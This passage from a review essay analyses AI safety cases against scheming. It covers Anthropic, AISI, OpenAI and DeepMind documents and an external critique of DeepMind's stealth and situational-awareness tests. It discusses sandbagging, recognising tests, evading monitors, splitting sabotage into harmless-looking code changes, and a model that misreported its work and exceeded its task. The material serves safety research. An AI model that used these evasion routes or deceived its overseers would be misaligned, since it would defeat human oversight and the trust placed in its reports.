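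Barrett and colleagues later used this template for their confidence estimates, and Feakins and colleagues found a missing argument step in it. Missing steps make defeaters less useful because a critic has to find an unstated inference before challenging it.

### Anthropic's three sketches

Also in November 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is one of the company's AI Safety Levels, which tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In the sketches, developers cannot rule out that an imagined model is able to cause a catastrophe, sandbag tests or undermine monitoring.

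These assumptions are about the model's abilities, so they do not establish whether it would want to do any of this. The developers may have some evidence that the model is not strategically deceptive, but in the imagined scenario they cannot make a simple case from it. Each sketch is an attempt to supply a better case. In one, the developers rely on control, so their case does not depend on the model having good motives. In another, they use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for signs of deception.

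The remaining sketch, which concerns incentives, relies most on conceptual reasoning. The developers argue that nothing in the model's training would have rewarded it for becoming a schemer. They can examine the training data and the scoring, but they also need a theory that connects these to the model's eventual goals. Carlsmith's example of a model that acquires a long-term goal by accident is a problem for such a theory, because the model could become a schemer even though scheming itself was never rewarded.

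An argument from incentives can therefore be strong against scheming that developers accidentally taught and weak against scheming that arose as a by-product.

### Mathematical theory as support for a safety claim

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI gave theory a more central role. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. They aim to show that the agent would not do so even though it could. Balesni and colleagues had considered this kind of full alignment argument premature six months earlier.

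The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one, so a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which side to believe. The safety case has four main claims:

- The agent has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that the agent is mostly honest.
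- The agent does not become much less honest after deployment.
- The agent works in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

Theory matters most to the second claim. Researchers can prove that honesty is the best strategy in idealised versions of the game. No number of observed debates could establish this, because judges may be unable to tell which answers were honest in the cases where debate is supposed to help them.

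A reader can check every step of these proofs, so they support a safety claim in a way that a counting argument could not. But like the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues, they describe the best strategy, and training may find a different one. The first claim is supposed to address this problem, because the developer can apply the theory to an agent that plays close enough to the best strategy.

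A scheming agent could interfere with that step. Training can only reward behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that never tried a particular honest argument would never learn to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore require guarantees that the agent explores enough different strategies for training to find the good ones. A dishonest debater might also construct an argument so long and complicated that its honest opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step.

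The tolerance for errors also has to account for where the errors fall. Suppose the agent answers 10,000 questions and is dishonest in 1% of them. If the 100 false answers are scattered at random, other researchers may notice and repair most of the damage. A scheming agent would put them where they did the most harm. The company therefore has to show that its research could withstand the 100 most harmful false answers, not just 100 random ones.

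Buhl, Pfau and colleagues present the remaining doubts as open research problems that would have to be solved before the argument was compelling. This is candid and suits a sketch, but for a real decision the developer would still need to know which of the four claims each problem threatens and whether the company could use the agent safely while that problem remained unsolved.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

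Some researchers doubt that safety cases are the right format. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 for publishing risk reports instead. As Feakins and colleagues describe his view, safety cases make people reason worse, and developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. One difference is that a risk report can conclude that the risk is high, whereas a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough.

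Anthropic published a pilot report of this kind in October 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly Claude Opus 4. It is one of the few documents in this group about a real model. The company concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

The company combined all three kinds of argument. It was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without someone noticing. It did not consider these general points sufficient, so it also examined specific pathways by which sabotage could lead to harm and what would prevent each one.

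This is an estimate of misalignment, unlike a control argument that assumes the model is misaligned. The conclusion did not rest on the estimate alone, because someone who rejected the claim about Opus 4's goals could still be reassured by its limited abilities. But scheming would cast doubt on the test results behind both points.

The company asked METR and an internal team to review the report and published both reviews, but it did not organise its own doubts as defeaters. The reviewers agreed with the overall rating but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. In a risk report, reviewers can accept the rating while rejecting some of the reasons for it. Under Assurance 2.0, any of these doubts that affected a necessary claim would have left the conclusion unsupported until someone answered it.

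Anthropic published another sabotage report in February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. The company again rated the risk very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. When a rating stays the same while models become more capable, reviewers should look closely at the reasons for it. If an earlier model was safe mainly because it was not very good at sabotage, there must be another reason to consider its successor safe, and evidence about motives is the hardest kind to provide.

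### Deceptive alignment as a hazard

Writing as safety engineers, Feakins, Habli and Morgan make one main criticism of these sketches in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to industries such as aviation, but leave out most of what those industries do. They argue that this justification fails if the methods do not carry over.

In their view, the most important omission is everything that happens before deployment. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. This criticism is especially relevant to scheming, because a scheming model may pass every test after training, while its training history could contain signs of how it acquired its goals.

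Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should directly address how far current training methods encourage deception. They note that Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI raise this only as an open question. Feakins and colleagues also object to AISI's suggestion of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

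Their own case study uses Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format common in British military aviation. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two "hazardous events", meaning events that can cause harm. The first is the system having capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing different ones.

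For each event, the argument covers controls during development, during deployment and afterwards. The supporting references include experiments, monitoring methods, the AISI debate sketch and Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which argues on largely conceptual grounds that training may well produce deceptive alignment. An argument like Hubinger's can explain why deceptive alignment belongs on the list of hazards, but it cannot help show that the developer has controlled it.

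Feakins and colleagues say that deceptive alignment is defined with less certainty than the other event. The diagram format includes assurance claim points, but the written case study does not work through individual defeaters. The case study would be more useful if it linked deceptive alignment to the test results this hazard casts doubt on.

The same problem affects their example of reducing risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, reported that a training method called deliberative alignment lowered scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But these percentages come from tests, and the rate would also fall if the training had taught the models to recognise tests. A developer should address that possibility before treating the measured rate as the full residual risk.

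Feakins and colleagues propose estimating and reducing the risk from misalignment, without assuming the worst. They point out that an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinitely severe, in which case even a tiny chance of one would outweigh everything else. They suggest using the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop adding precautions once the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

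That principle does not remove the difficulty. If the possible loss is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability. If the loss is finite but enormous, the company needs a rough idea of its probability to know what a precaution is worth. For deceptive alignment, the company would have to base much of that estimate on the disputed conceptual arguments.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

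Developers may also need a safety case before they have a finished model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard.

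The guidelines followed the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents caused damage during an evaluation, long before any customer used them. They cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

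OpenAI says developers should try to prevent misalignment and contain whatever remains. To prevent it, they should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block further progress. They should also stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. The argument for this is partly conceptual, since a model that is penalised for stating a bad plan in its reasoning may learn to follow the plan without stating it. To contain the remaining misalignment, developers should isolate and monitor the models, and store records of their actions where nobody can alter them.

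These are guidelines for a safety case, so they do not yet form an argument with a top-level claim and defeaters. The nearest equivalent to defeaters is a section on dissents, or "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. A staff member could use one to argue that a model might sandbag, even without having found a model that did. Answering the objection matters as much as raising it. The guidelines call for senior leaders to approve a run, but approval alone does not show that anyone has answered the objection.

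The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of known risks, which is again the problem of incomplete defeaters. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevented it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's motives as well as about the safeguard, and the evidence about motives is more worrying.

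On the day the guidelines appeared, news also broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need a conceptual argument to stop this release, because the model misbehaved openly enough for tests to catch it. A conceptual argument would matter more for a model with improved test results, because the developer would have to decide whether the model had become more honest or only better at appearing honest.

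By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access. OpenAI therefore starts close to a worst-case assumption and later relies more on an estimate of the model's motives.

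This order is practical, since customers have little use for a model without internet access. But the developer gathers much of the evidence for alignment while the model has little freedom, then relies on it when the model has more. This assumes that the model will behave similarly in both settings, and an argument that the model might scheme gives reason to doubt that. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for ways out of its containment. If those models held back, the containment would seem stronger than it was.

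Outside assessors have started to examine some of these premises. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

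- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Each claim is specific enough for a critic to attach a defeater to it. The claims also depend on one another, because a lack of detected subversion means little if the assessors could not have detected it. Suppose a subversive model had an 80% chance of attempting subversion during internal use. If the assessors would recognise an attempt 90% of the time, they would still find nothing in 28% of cases (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Assuming no false alarms, finding nothing would then be about 3.6 times as likely with an honest model as with a subversive one. If they would recognise an attempt only 20% of the time, the ratio would be about 1.2, and finding nothing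 would be almost no evidence that the model was honest.

The claim about training resembles Anthropic's incentives sketch from two years earlier and has the same gap. Even if Apollo shows that training did not encourage subversion, OpenAI will still need to argue that models do not become subversive in other ways. But Apollo can examine real training data, unreleased models and records of flagged behaviour, which were hypothetical in the 2024 sketches. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

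### The documents compared

| Document | Where scheming comes in | Form of the doubts | What would close them | Conceptual support for safety | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | A possible cause of catastrophe, most important for trustworthiness | A separate risk case | Reviewers weigh it against the safety case | Motives do not matter if the model cannot do harm or safeguards would stop it | Depends on the category of argument |
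| Balesni and colleagues, 2024 | The main hazard, and a reason to distrust tests | Assumptions to justify | Tests and further research | Scheming requires certain abilities | Assumed for control; estimated for alignment |
| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | A doubt about tests of cyber ability | Defeaters | Evidence from the developer who completes the template | Failure at stand-in tasks shows inability to do the real ones | Neither; scheming is one doubt among several |
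| Anthropic's ASL-4 sketches, 2024 | Abilities that developers cannot rule out | Assumptions and open questions | Control, interpretability or analysis of incentives | Training that does not reward scheming is unlikely to produce it | Assumed for control; estimated in the other two |
| Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025 | Sabotage by a research agent | Open research problems | Theory, training and a setting that tolerates errors | Honesty is the best strategy in an idealised debate | Argues that training makes the agent honest |
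| Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025 and 2026 | Specific pathways to sabotage | Prose and published reviews | Evidence on goals, abilities and safeguards, with some risk left over | The listed pathways are the important ones | Estimated |
| Feakins and colleagues, 2026 | A hazardous event | Confidence points and residual risks | Controls throughout the system's life | The controls address the causes of deception | Estimated and reduced |
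| OpenAI's training guidelines, 2026 | Incidents to prevent, contain and investigate | Dissents and residual risks | Safeguards, investigation and senior approval | Penalising stated bad plans may teach models to hide them | Close to a worst case in training; estimated more as access grows |

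## DeepMind's scheming inability case and its external review

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case about scheming by a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They make an inability argument: even if the model had goals its developers did not intend, it would be too poor at scheming to cause severe harm.

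*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reports a detailed critique of the case by six reviewers. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented, so the review is not a neutral test of that method. They had little contact with DeepMind, though Phuong explained the intended meaning of the top-level claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft.

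### The argument

The case has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

Stealth here is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm.

DeepMind's case is easier to make because it only has to show that the model lacks either stealth or awareness. If a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness, and the two judgements are independent, the reader can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But this is reassuring only if severe harm requires both abilities. If either were enough on its own, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both, and the reader could be only 64%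 confident of that (0.8 × 0.8).

The reviewers think DeepMind should have to show that a model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. They describe a model with stealth but no awareness, which finds what it needs to know in the text it is processing. They also describe a model with awareness but no stealth, which persuades employees to relax their oversight, or does harm openly because the people around it approve. Open harm is an odd objection to a case about scheming, which is covert by definition. The assumption that the stealth and awareness tests are independent is a bigger worry, because a model that sandbagged the stealth tests would probably sandbag the awareness tests too.

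### The sixteen tests

DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and released them for others to use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classes them as tests of what a model can do, not of what it is inclined to do. The reviewers found the stealth tests very uneven as evidence:

| Stealth test | What the model has to do | Value as evidence about stealth |
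|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Take an opportunity for subversion and hide the traces | Fairly high |
| Classifier evasion | Get prohibited content past an automated monitor | Fairly high |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Carry out a covert plan over a long series of steps | Limited, because a poor planner would also fail |
| Oversight pattern | Spot a pattern in human oversight | Low |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision the wrong way | Low, because it mostly tests persuasion |

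Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the two most informative tests, where a model as stealthy as a highly skilled human should have done much better. The decision sabotage results are less reassuring, because current models swayed people's decisions without anyone noticing 35% to 56% of the time. Barrett and colleagues later noted that models outperformed humans on two of the five stealth tests. DeepMind had few human results, and those were noisy, so this does not show that the models are stealthier than people, but it does make the comparison hard to rely on.

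The eleven awareness tests overlap heavily. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests, none of which Gemini could pass reliably.

Phuong and colleagues divide situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking out more of them. A model that knew a good deal about its situation could still fail to change the file because it gave up early or handled its tools badly. It could also have understood the situation and chosen not to act. Most of the tests last a single session, so they miss anything a model with memory might piece together over several weeks.

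The reviewers then judged how strongly the evidence supports each claim, on a scale that runs from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
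| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

They did not publish likelihood ratios, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. They say the exercise made them think harder, but admit that its results were not directly useful. Still, the table shows where the problem lies, since a reader can accept that Gemini failed the tests but reasonably doubt that it lacks the abilities.

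Sandbagging, or holding back on purpose, makes that doubt harder to remove. The evidence that Gemini understands its situation too poorly to see any reason to hold back comes from the tests themselves, so using it to rule out sandbagging would be circular. DeepMind listed sandbagging among its own doubts but, according to the reviewers, took no measures against it. To rule it out, DeepMind would need evidence that did not depend on Gemini's cooperation, such as the results of further training designed to draw out any hidden awareness.

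### Theory 1

The whole case depends on the first premise, which the reviewers call Theory 1. Even if Gemini had failed all sixteen tests, we could conclude nothing about severe harm unless causing it required the abilities that the tests measure.

For the stealth half of Theory 1, Phuong and colleagues argue by analogy with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of a top human. In DeepMind's diagram, the evidence for this has the label "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no worked examples or case studies. They divide the analogy into three assumptions:

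- Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees.
- AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

DeepMind itself lists reasons to doubt the assumptions about AI agents. An agent may act too fast for its overseers or write more code than anyone can review properly, and a company may reduce oversight to save money.

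For the awareness half, DeepMind cites two works under the label "expert consensus". They are Ajeya Cotra's 2022 post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. Both make largely conceptual arguments that advanced AI may be dangerous, and DeepMind uses them to support a claim that a model is safe.

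That is fine in principle, unless one accepts the asymmetry thesis. Cotra describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about how they train and deploy it. If she is right, a model that cannot reason about this cannot deceive them in this way. An explanation of how a disaster would happen often identifies a step that somebody could block.

However, showing that awareness can lead to harm does not show that harm requires it. The reviewers conclude that Cotra's post supports the view that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but that it does not determine how much or how to measure it. Ngo and colleagues also consider awareness important for deceptive alignment, but they discuss failures that need no awareness, such as a model exploiting a flaw in its reward or learning a goal that goes wrong in a new setting. The reviewers complain that DeepMind left these failures out.

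That complaint is only partly fair. If the case is about scheming, a model that exploits its reward without hiding anything is outside its scope. Scheming also requires some awareness almost by definition, because a system cannot deliberately hide from overseers it knows nothing about.

The word "basic" is much harder to justify. DeepMind cites three more papers on the level and type of awareness involved. Two show that researchers can measure awareness and that it seems to increase with model size, but they do not show at what point it becomes dangerous. The third connects a model's knowledge of itself to its ability to act on that knowledge, which is closer to what DeepMind needs, but it does not establish a threshold either. The literature therefore supports the premise that a schemer needs some awareness, but not the stronger premise DeepMind needs, that a model which fails these particular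 tests has too little awareness to scheme.

The threshold may also depend on the software around the model. A company might give its agent a memory, internal documents and access to tools, from which it could learn much of what it would otherwise have to work out. The agent might also need less skill at concealment if it can take a series of steps that each look harmless to a monitor. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the memory, the monitors and the people in charge. DeepMind's tests cover only one of these, the language model.

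### Two accidents as counterexamples

The reviewers challenged the stealth half of Theory 1 with cases of severe harm that happened under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change reached a privileged system and got past the usual controls without any stealth.

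Knight Capital is a poor example even by the reviewers' own standard, because it lost less than half their financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the threshold for severe harm, so it refutes one of DeepMind's claims as written: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." It also bears on the top-level claim in the diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because a misaligned model can also make mistakes. But Phuong and colleagues repeatedly say that they are addressing severe harm via scheming, and the outage did not involve scheming.

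The accident still has some bearing on scheming. If reviewers can miss a destructive change by an honest engineer, they can miss the same change by a saboteur, who can call it a mistake afterwards. That would not take exceptional stealth, but a saboteur could not rely on it working. If the checks missed one harmful change in 1,000, an agent that submitted 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Its overseers would probably catch nearly all of the others, though, and become suspicious of the agent. Making hundreds of failed attempts look like ordinary bugs would be difficult, and neither accident shows how much stealth that takes. The agent would also have to know which changes would do serious damage, so the accidents do little to challenge the awareness half of Theory 1.

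The reviewers mention a better example, the French bank Société Générale, only in passing. In 2008 the bank lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had deliberately hidden unauthorised positions from it while under ordinary oversight. The loss was far above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the highly skilled exceptions it allows for. But unless it specifies in advance what counts as top human-level stealth, it can say the same of anyone who succeeds, and nothing could count against the premise.

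The CrowdStrike accident is therefore a valid counterexample to DeepMind's wording, but it only suggests that the claim about scheming is wrong. DeepMind could easily fix the wording by limiting the top-level claim to scheming. Assuming that a schemer needs less than top human-level stealth would be harder, because the developer would have to show that the model's stealth is below a lower threshold.

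### Twenty defeaters

Two of the reviewers went through every element of the argument and listed 20 defeaters. They marked 10 of these as doubts DeepMind had already noted.

| Part of the case | Noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim, and the need for both abilities | None | The claim is too broad; stealth alone may be enough; awareness alone may be enough; the deployment may supply part of both |
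| Need for awareness | None | Access or information may take its place; there is no expert consensus on the level required |
| Need for stealth, given human oversight | Superhuman skill at something else, such as coding; greater speed; more opportunities than employees have; weaker oversight of AI than of people; economic pressure to weaken it | There is no evidence that the oversight works |
| Stealth tests | Too hard or too specific; sandbagging or other misleading results; few and noisy human results | They leave out the software around the model |
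| Awareness tests | Too hard or too specific; sandbagging or other misleading results | The pass mark is arbitrary; the tasks are too narrow |

The split is even partly because sandbagging is counted once for each set of tests. It also slightly understates DeepMind's openness, because the reviewers present the arbitrary pass mark as their own addition but elsewhere quote Phuong and colleagues as calling their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

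DeepMind questioned its own tests and how much stealth an AI would need. None of the doubts credited to it concerns whether severe harm requires situational awareness, the premise it took from Cotra and from Ngo and colleagues.

Phuong and colleagues considered their doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. This left the top-level claim unsupported under Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers did not estimate confidence in it.

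### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, in which they argue that DeepMind has not justified its top-level claim. They do not argue that the claim is false, so their counter-cases are less ambitious than the kind Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

The reviewers object that a model could sandbag the tests, that the tests cover a narrow range of tasks, and that testing alone cannot establish failure rates of around one in a billion. DeepMind never claimed such precision. In the abstract of their paper, Phuong and colleagues describe a model that fails the tests as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. A stronger objection is that a test for stealth stops working once a model is stealthy enough to defeat it, and DeepMind does not explain how anyone would notice when that had happened.

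Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it, or how quickly. Reviewers get tired, ignore alerts after too many false alarms, and come to trust a system that is usually right. If the model also helps write the software that monitors it, it could attack that oversight.

The last counter-case is that no set of test results can justify deployment without assurance about the organisation. Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next update. The model might interfere with the software that tests it. DeepMind also makes no commitment about who could halt a deployment if there were commercial pressure to continue.

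The counter-case on oversight seems the most damaging because the stealth a model needs depends on who is watching. A model might need exceptional skill to get past a careful security team but hardly any to get past one busy engineer. Until DeepMind describes the oversight, "top human-level stealth" is not a definite requirement. The argument about organisations may also be correct, but it is less specific to this safety case because a critic could make it against almost any published case for a frontier model.

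### What DeepMind was claiming

How serious these gaps are depends on what the case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as exploratory research. The model card cites the paper, which suggests the case may have played some part in the decision. But version 3.0 of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published later that year, calls its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

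The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision. If the paper was only research, DeepMind did not need to supply a hazard log, a quantified risk target or an estimate of residual risk, and much of the criticism does not apply. The objections to Theory 1 still apply, because a research paper also needs good support for its premises.

The scope is also unclear. DeepMind limited the case to internal deployment but did not explain whether this meant use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It expected the conclusion to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers note that DeepMind would spend those months trying to make its models better at planning, understanding their surroundings and modelling what others think. These abilities all make a model more useful, but they also contribute to stealth or awareness. The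 top-level claim was apparently broad on purpose. As the reviewers understand it, DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

The reviewers also praise the case for its clear argument and thoughtful tests, and describe DeepMind as unusually explicit about its reasoning and about what might be wrong with it. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular. They could write such a detailed criticism only because DeepMind had published so much.

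In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the treatment of misalignment was still "exploratory". Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still groups stealth and situational awareness together, in a section on a "tracked capability level" for the two abilities.

Researchers have also tested whether Gemini models are inclined to scheme, a question the inability case set aside. A reader responding to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* mentions a finding that Gemini 3.1 produced more reasoning related to scheming than versions 3.0 and 2.5, and asks whether the newer model is better at recognising opportunities to scheme or less well aligned. The first would weaken a safety case based on inability, and the second would weaken one based on alignment. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the tests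 reduced sabotage, so some of the behaviour may depend on wording.

Google DeepMind describes safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon that monitor the model's step-by-step reasoning and actions, and stop it when necessary. These are control measures, so they could be useful even if the model were good at scheming, provided the monitor still detected what the model was doing.

### The RobotCorp trial

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues, including two of the DeepMind reviewers, tried to use the case as a customer might. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played both the experts who write the safety case and the manager who has to rely on it.

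In other industries, a company that buys a safety-critical component often gets a safety case for it and builds its own case around that. The team hoped to use DeepMind's case in the same way, but ran into three problems:

- DeepMind's claim applies to use inside Google, under Google's oversight.
- The threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers had put at $1 billion, was much too high. RobotCorp could not accept a loss of more than $10 million, any deaths, or more than one casualty.
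- The case still had unresolved defeaters.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability case "was in fact a control case", because it relies on oversight by people at Google, which a customer who gets the model doesn't have. This is right about stealth, since DeepMind inferred how much stealth a model needs from the quality of the oversight. But it is slightly too strong as a claim about the whole case, because the situational awareness tests are evidence about the model wherever it runs.

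The team therefore designed its own safeguards. They limited the agent to RobotCorp's product developers and wrote a new top-level claim that the probability of unacceptable harm over the next three months is below one in 10,000. They allocated half of that risk to human malice and a quarter to mistakes, which left one in 40,000 for scheming. They did not derive the one-in-10,000 figure, and they recorded this as a defeater.

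The part of the case about scheming through product code has three layers: DeepMind's inability argument, physical limits on the robots that no software can override, and checks on the agent's code before it enters the product. Here the team withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. They instead assume an adversary that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and the review process, and can spread one harmful change across many small ones. The checks must catch a specified proportion of the harmful changes that testers plant. Automated tools run where the agent cannot alter them, and software examines all the agent's past contributions together.

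This removed four earlier doubts, including the doubt that the agent might be a better programmer than its reviewers, because the case no longer assumes that it isn't. The team deliberately left sandbagging out of this layer because the checks examine the code the agent writes, regardless of how it performed in tests. That is reasonable if the planted changes are as ingenious as the agent's own would be. But if the agent had hidden its ability, the testers might not know how ingenious to make them.

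Most of the argument inherited from DeepMind failed review. Of the 18 defeaters in the new case, 11 attack the inability layer. The team also checked four of DeepMind's simplifications, such as using human stealth as a stand-in for AI stealth, and found none close enough to the truth to be useful. They left the inability layer in the draft but planned to delete it from the next version.

The new case assumes that Gemini is misaligned, so it does not need a theory of the model's motivation and discusses motivation only briefly. When the team compared the case with guidance on insider threats from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, they noticed that the guidance lists motivation as a precursor of harm, alongside capability and opportunity.

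Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply safety cases that customers can build on, with the conditions of use clearly stated. An inability case that assumed nothing about oversight would be especially useful. But after the Hugging Face attack, they doubt that such arguments will remain viable for the most capable models, which would leave customers to design their own controls.

RobotCorp had not yet built its controls. The team noted that the evidence for nearly every check on the agent's code was still "to be gathered". They also knew of no established practice for judging how well the analysis of the agent's whole history should work. They therefore changed the decision from whether to approve the agent for use to whether to pay for the controls and the evidence. The head of product development would consider this at a gate review, an internal checkpoint at which a company decides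 whether a project should continue.

An unfinished safety case can support that decision because it only has to show that a complete one looks achievable, and the company can stop if the evidence is disappointing. However, the team did not estimate what the controls would cost or how much time the coding agent would save, so the head of product development would not know whether the work was worth paying for.
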